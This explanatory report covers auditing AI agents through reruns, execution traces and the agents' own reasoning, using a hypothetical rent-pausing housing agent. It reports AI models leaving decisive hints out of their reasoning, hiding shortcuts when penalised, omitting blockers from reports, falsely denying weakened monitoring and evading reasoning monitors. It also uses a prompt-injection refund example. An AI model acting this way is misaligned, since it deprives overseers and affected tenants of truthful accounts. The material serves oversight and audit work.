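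If the agent also wrote "unreachable" in the tenant's case file, correcting the history leaves the error in the file, so the test measures only the effect of showing the agent its own note. To measure the full effect of the original mistake, the tester would have to restart the agent from a point before it wrote the note.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give two measurements as warnings. The first is a real version of the two-rules problem. In a public collection of attacks on AI agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had arrived through replies from online services, rather than through files or the agent's memory. But 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify used that route, so the high share of successes isn't evidence that service replies are more dangerous. After they adjusted for the type of attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for the other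 routes, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, which is too wide to establish which route is more dangerous or whether they differ at all.

The second measurement, which concerns step 2, used 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Five copies of each state were restored and run. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model was involved.

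| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies agreed with one another | 24 of 24 states | 24 of 24 states |
| Restored copies differed from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also saving the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The copies matched their snapshots byte for byte, but the snapshots did not record how many "random" numbers the live run had already used. A computer draws these numbers from a long fixed list. The restored copies started again from the top of the list, so they all drew the same numbers as each other, but not the numbers that the live run drew next.

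A team that compared its copies only with one another would have seen perfect agreement and trusted a faulty test. Comparing final results wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because the script retried its tool calls until they worked, so every run ended with the same result.

Because no language model took part, Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't know whether a mismatch like this would change what a real agent does. In a separate small check with models, all 34 repeated calls gave identical output on a server they controlled, but none of four did on a model hosted by another company. Testers of hosted models may therefore have to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs.

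They have not yet carried out a full test of the kind they propose, and as far as they can tell, few others have. Two AI coders reviewed summaries of 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a working state partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three. These counts are rough because the coders saw only the summaries.

### Making one decision again

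*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that intervenes in an agent's run. In its example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The agent had already decided on the refund before it called the tool, so the tool call is the wrong step to blame, even though it issued the refund.

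The method returns to a chosen step, has the agent make that decision again from the same information, and lets it carry on to the end. It does this many times for each step and counts the bad outcomes. With 20 reruns per step, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Decision made again | Reruns that ended in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 6 of 20 |
| Decide to refund | 6 of 20 |
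| Call the refund tool | 20 of 20 |
| Write the confirmation | 20 of 20 |

Restarting a run at the order lookup also reruns the refund decision, so the lookup misleadingly seems to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, here the decision to refund.

That answer identifies the last point at which the agent might have avoided the refund, but not what in the agent's information led to it. Shah's method can also edit the history or replace a tool's result to test this. To investigate the tenants' complaint, the auditor would need to use one of these options to change only the name. If the agent paused the payment in 47 of 50 reruns with the foreign name and 46 of 50 with a familiar one, the name probably had little effect on that claim.

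Some failures happen only when two mistakes combine. Shah tested such a case on an artificial model. The run always failed when both mistakes stayed in place. It failed 30% of the time when the model remade only one of the two decisions, and 9% when it remade both. Restoring one mistake therefore raises the failure rate by 21 percentage points, and restoring the other as well raises it by another 70. Since either mistake could be restored first, each one's fair share of the increase is the average of 21 and 70, or 45.5 points, which is called its Shapley value. Shah's software estimated the two shares at 44 and 45 points.

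Shah has tested the method only on artificial models like this one, where the true cause was known in advance. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects. This seriously limits its use for the housing agency, because each rerun on the live payment system could stop someone's rent payment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah proposes measuring how closely a rerun matches the original but gives no figure.

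Reruns can also mislead if a tester stops at the first success. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had language models diagnose failed runs in a simulated online shop. Each diagnosis was one corrected action, which they compared with a placebo in which the agent repeated its original action and then carried on. When they restarted failed runs from random steps without any correction, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

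In one case, the agent had sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. With the email replaced, all five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five placebo reruns. Another model proposed changing the refund one step earlier. None of the five reruns with that correction succeeded, compared with three of five placebo reruns, so the correction seems to have made failure more likely.

*CausalFlow* (2026) doesn't make this comparison in its basic score, which counts a step as responsible if any of several replacement actions leads to success. If each rerun had a 28% chance of succeeding by luck, five attempts would produce at least one success about 80% of the time, so a harmless step could easily be counted as responsible. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends treating a cause found in a log as a hypothesis and testing it with repeated changes instead of a single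 rerun.

Even a correction that works better than the placebo might not reveal the original cause. Canale and Soulis stress that they credit an action that repairs the run, and the run may have first gone wrong somewhere else. A better email can fix the compensation case without showing why the agent wrote a bad one.

### The best case for explaining from traces

Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts for each failed run, and no agency will do that for every paused payment. Each paused payment already has a trace, so it makes sense to get as much reliable information from traces as possible.

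Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, make the strongest attempt so far. Their software splits the user's request into separate requirements. A language model then uses the trace to propose statements about each requirement, citing a logged entry to support each statement. An ordinary program removes any statement that cites a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry. A language model then writes the explanation from the checked statements, not the raw trace.

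The software also compares what the agent did with the evidence it had. It treats the agent's own notes and a tool's results as separate kinds of evidence. For the requirement "establish whether the tenant has moved", some of the possible labels are:

| What the agent did next | Evidence in the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paused the payment | The register shows a new address | Externally grounded |
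| Paused the payment | Only the agent's own note says so | Self-grounded |
| Paused the payment | None | Ungrounded |
| Searched the register again | The register had already answered | Missed external evidence |

The software ran on 548 traces from agents that answer questions using tools. An annotator built a reference report by hand for 32 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the software's reports scored 0.816 for how much of the reference they got right. The language model the software uses scored 0.061 when it had to fill in the whole report at once. The scoring was strict, since any error about a requirement at a given step counted against the report.

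The written explanations improved too. In 26 comparisons with explanations the model had written straight from the trace, human evaluation rated the new ones more faithful 20 times and equally faithful six times. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small, so a stronger one might do much better without this help. An agency should also be careful about having another AI check such explanations, because an AI judge approved 83% of those written straight from traces, while only 22% passed human evaluation.

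Vineis and colleagues state that the software can explain only what the trace contains. They don't claim to judge whether the agent's final answer was right, and finding failures is not their main aim.

Their method can't settle the tenants' complaint either. An agent that followed the name rule would still have checked the register, found a new address and paused the payment. Whether the agent followed the name rule or the address rule, the report would correctly label the pause "externally grounded" and point accurately to the register entry.

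For many other complaints, this kind of report may be enough. A tenant who wants to know whether the agency had any evidence of a move doesn't need to know what caused the agent to act. If the label is "ungrounded", a caseworker has good reason to restore the rent at once. The agency could produce such a report for every pause and reserve reruns for disputes about cause and for a regular sample of claims in which it changes only the name.

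## What an AI agent's own explanation is worth as evidence

An execution trace contains the agent's own writing as well as responses from the register and the payment system. Before the housing agent paused rent payment 4471, it wrote "flat number differs, tenant has probably moved, pause". When its run ended at 3:00, it reported that it had checked every claim on the night's list. On Friday a caseworker asked it why it had paused the payment, and it wrote a fluent paragraph about the reliability of landlord registers. The agency could keep all three texts in one log, where they would look much alike.

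| Text | When the agent writes it | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Before the action | What led to the action |
| Report | After the work | What the agent did, found and failed to do |
| Justification | When someone asks | Whether a good reason for the action exists |

Only the reasoning can have affected the pause. A language model writes text piece by piece, and what it has already written is part of the input for the next piece. The reasoning written at 2:14 could therefore have changed what the agent did a second later.

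Friday's paragraph came three days too late for that. By then the agent had no memory of the night beyond what the agency had stored, so it had to read the log as a caseworker would. It may also have been running on a newer model. Its answer isn't a recollection, but it may still point to something worth checking.

The wording of a question can also affect the agent's answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. An investigator who asks "Did you pause this because of the tenant's name?" may get an apology and a yes, which would be about as weak a piece of evidence as a denial.

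### Testing reasoning with a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, includes what really drove an answer:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They look for any mention of the hint in the reasoning.

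An auditor who reruns the housing agent with only the tenant's name changed has done the equivalent of the first three steps. If the agent pauses the payment when the name is foreign and makes it when the name is familiar, but refers only to the flat number in its reasoning, the reasoning leaves out the fact that decided the outcome.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, yet only one of 426 reviewed explanations for biased answers mentioned the bias. On questions designed to reveal social prejudice, the models gave plausible reasons for stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype, which is very close to what the tenants' group suspects.

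Those models reasoned in writing only when asked to. Later "reasoning models", which developers train to write at length before answering, did better but still performed poorly. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

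Some newer models acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did, so an agency can't assume that a larger model will acknowledge hints more often.

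Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, 35.5%. This is a bad sign for agents that keep notes, since an agent that repeats an earlier mistake because of its notes might well not mention them.

These percentages depend on who or what decides that a hint was "acknowledged". When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A supplier that advertises a single score for honest reasoning should have to explain how it calculated it.

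A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but a keyword search may not support that conclusion, since a short answer leaves out most things. Still, an agency that logs only final answers, or only a supplier's summary of the reasoning, could lose most of the acknowledgments.

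An agent's explanation is much stronger evidence when it mentions a factor than when it leaves one out. Suppose the tenant's name decides 10 of every 100 pauses, and the agent never mentions the name when it played no part. Under these assumptions, any mention of the name shows that it decided the pause. If the agent's reasoning mentions the name in 25% of the cases where it mattered, the name still decided 7.7% of the pauses where it isn't mentioned. If the rate is 89.9%, that figure falls to 1.1%. Both rates come from tests that used exam questions, so they shouldn't be applied directly to a benefits agency.

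### Penalising what the model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model when its reasoning revealed something bad. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, also acted on the model's written reasoning. The run did not produce any released model. Developers may be tempted to use such penalties deliberately to improve an agent.

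According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model's explanations included 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the explanations would have seen a slight improvement, even though the number left out had risen from 11 to 46.

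Google also compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

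Training that never penalises an agent's reasoning may still make that reasoning less informative. In small artificial tasks, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for admitting a form of cheating in its final answer also removed the admission from its reasoning. A benefits agency could cause the same problem unintentionally if it trains its agent to write tidy reports and its graders mark down sentences like "I could not check this". The agent may then stop writing such sentences even in its reasoning.

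### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent's reports need checking, and they are easier to check than its reasoning because most of what they describe happened in another system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two models that took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, has a section called "Blocker Deception".

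If the landlord register goes offline for a few minutes during the housing agent's run, a reviewer can compare the agent's report with records the agent didn't write.

| The agent's report | Another system's record | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all 1,200 claims | The register answered queries on 1,162 claims; queries on the other 38 timed out | 38 claims went unchecked |
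| Paused 31 payments | The payment system confirmed 31 pauses | The report is right about this |

The auditor has to match the records claim by claim. If the agent had queried 38 claims twice and missed another 38, the register would still show 1,200 answers and the totals would agree. The same check can expose an outright false statement. For example, when an OpenAI agent denied having weakened its monitoring, a change log kept by the monitoring system could have shown that the denial was false.

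Some obstacles aren't recorded by any other system. If the agent opens a tenant's scanned letter and can't read it, the file store records only that it opened the letter. The agent's written reasoning may then be the best evidence against its report. An agent that wrote "scan illegible, assume no change" and later reported "letter reviewed" had already noted the problem when it wrote the report. This doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, but if the letter was about the new flat number, the tenant has been harmed either way.

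OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The agency could require every report to list what the agent tried and failed to do. An ordinary program could then compare that list with the errors in the gateway's log. If the list is empty but the log contains 38 timeouts, a person should review the report before anyone relies on it.

### Tasks that need reasoning

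Written reasoning is worth keeping because it sometimes contains evidence found nowhere else. OpenAI has published an example in which a model had instructions not to write code. In its reasoning, the model considered whether anyone would find out, noted that its use of the code tool would be visible, and decided to obey. A log of its actions would show only that it followed instructions, but the reasoning gives an investigator grounds to ask what it does when its tool use isn't visible.

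Reasoning should also be harder to fake on difficult tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem in one step has to work out the intermediate steps somewhere, most obviously in its written reasoning. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had seen no sign of the model hiding one line of thought inside ordinary text about something else, so it thought the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors.

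But models can do more and more without writing anything down. The newsletter Transformer reports an evaluation by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without written reasoning. Comparing two addresses takes a clerk a few seconds, so the housing agent did not need to write its note about the flat number in order to decide. By this argument, the note is among the weakest evidence that written reasoning can provide. The reasoning of an agent that spent hours getting into a government server would be much stronger evidence.

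A hard task makes an agent's stated reasoning better evidence only if the agent solved the task itself, instead of copying the answer from a file it had found. Anthropic found that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. A likely explanation is that a model given a hint doesn't need to work out the answer.

The sceptics expect the value of written reasoning to fall further. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports them. It examined how well models work without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Better basic training and some design changes improved how well models worked without it, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and text written by other models could increase their control over it. The paper calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will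 become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes further and expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value "where it matters", if it has any now. He still grants that monitors could catch some attempts at sabotage when they see both the reasoning and the actions. This fits research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) that suggests monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

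An agency should therefore keep the reasoning and investigate anything alarming in it, but it shouldn't close a complaint because the reasoning looks innocent.

### Corroboration

An agent's explanation is more like the output of an instrument whose error rate someone has to establish than like a witness statement, although lawyers may be inclined to treat it as testimony. Courts can test a witness by cross-examination and punish lying, but an agent can't be punished, and questioning it produces new text that may depend on how the lawyer phrased the question. A draft US rule of evidence, published for comment in August 2025, treated machine-generated evidence in roughly the same way, as output whose reliability has to be shown. Under the draft, a party offering such evidence without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the standard of reliability that courts apply to experts.

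Different bodies can ask for different support, depending on their powers.

| Who asks | What they could ask for | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A court or tribunal | The full reasoning, with an outside timestamp earlier than the pause | That the agent wrote it before acting, and nobody shortened it |
| A court or tribunal | Reruns with only the disputed fact changed | Whether the name affected the outcome |
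| An auditor | Gateway and payment records for every claim in the report | Whether the work took place |
| An auditor | Hint tests on the agency's own kind of claim, with the current model | How often the reasoning omits something that mattered |
| A regulator | The supplier's account of any training that penalised or rewarded the reasoning, or admissions in the output | Whether training has made silence less informative |

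If the agency offers the paragraph the agent wrote on Friday in its defence, the tribunal should also ask for the question that prompted it, the model version, and the records the agent could read at the time. The tribunal can then at least find out whether the agent was summarising the log or inventing a reason. The agency would then have to adopt the reason and support it with evidence from 2:14.

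The supplier's account of training is the hardest to get because the agency can't reconstruct it from its own records. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report on this.

Even an open supplier may not know, when it sells a model, how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control, stronger than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. An agency that had relied on the model's reasoning in an appeal would have had to go back and work out which of its findings depended on that reasoning.
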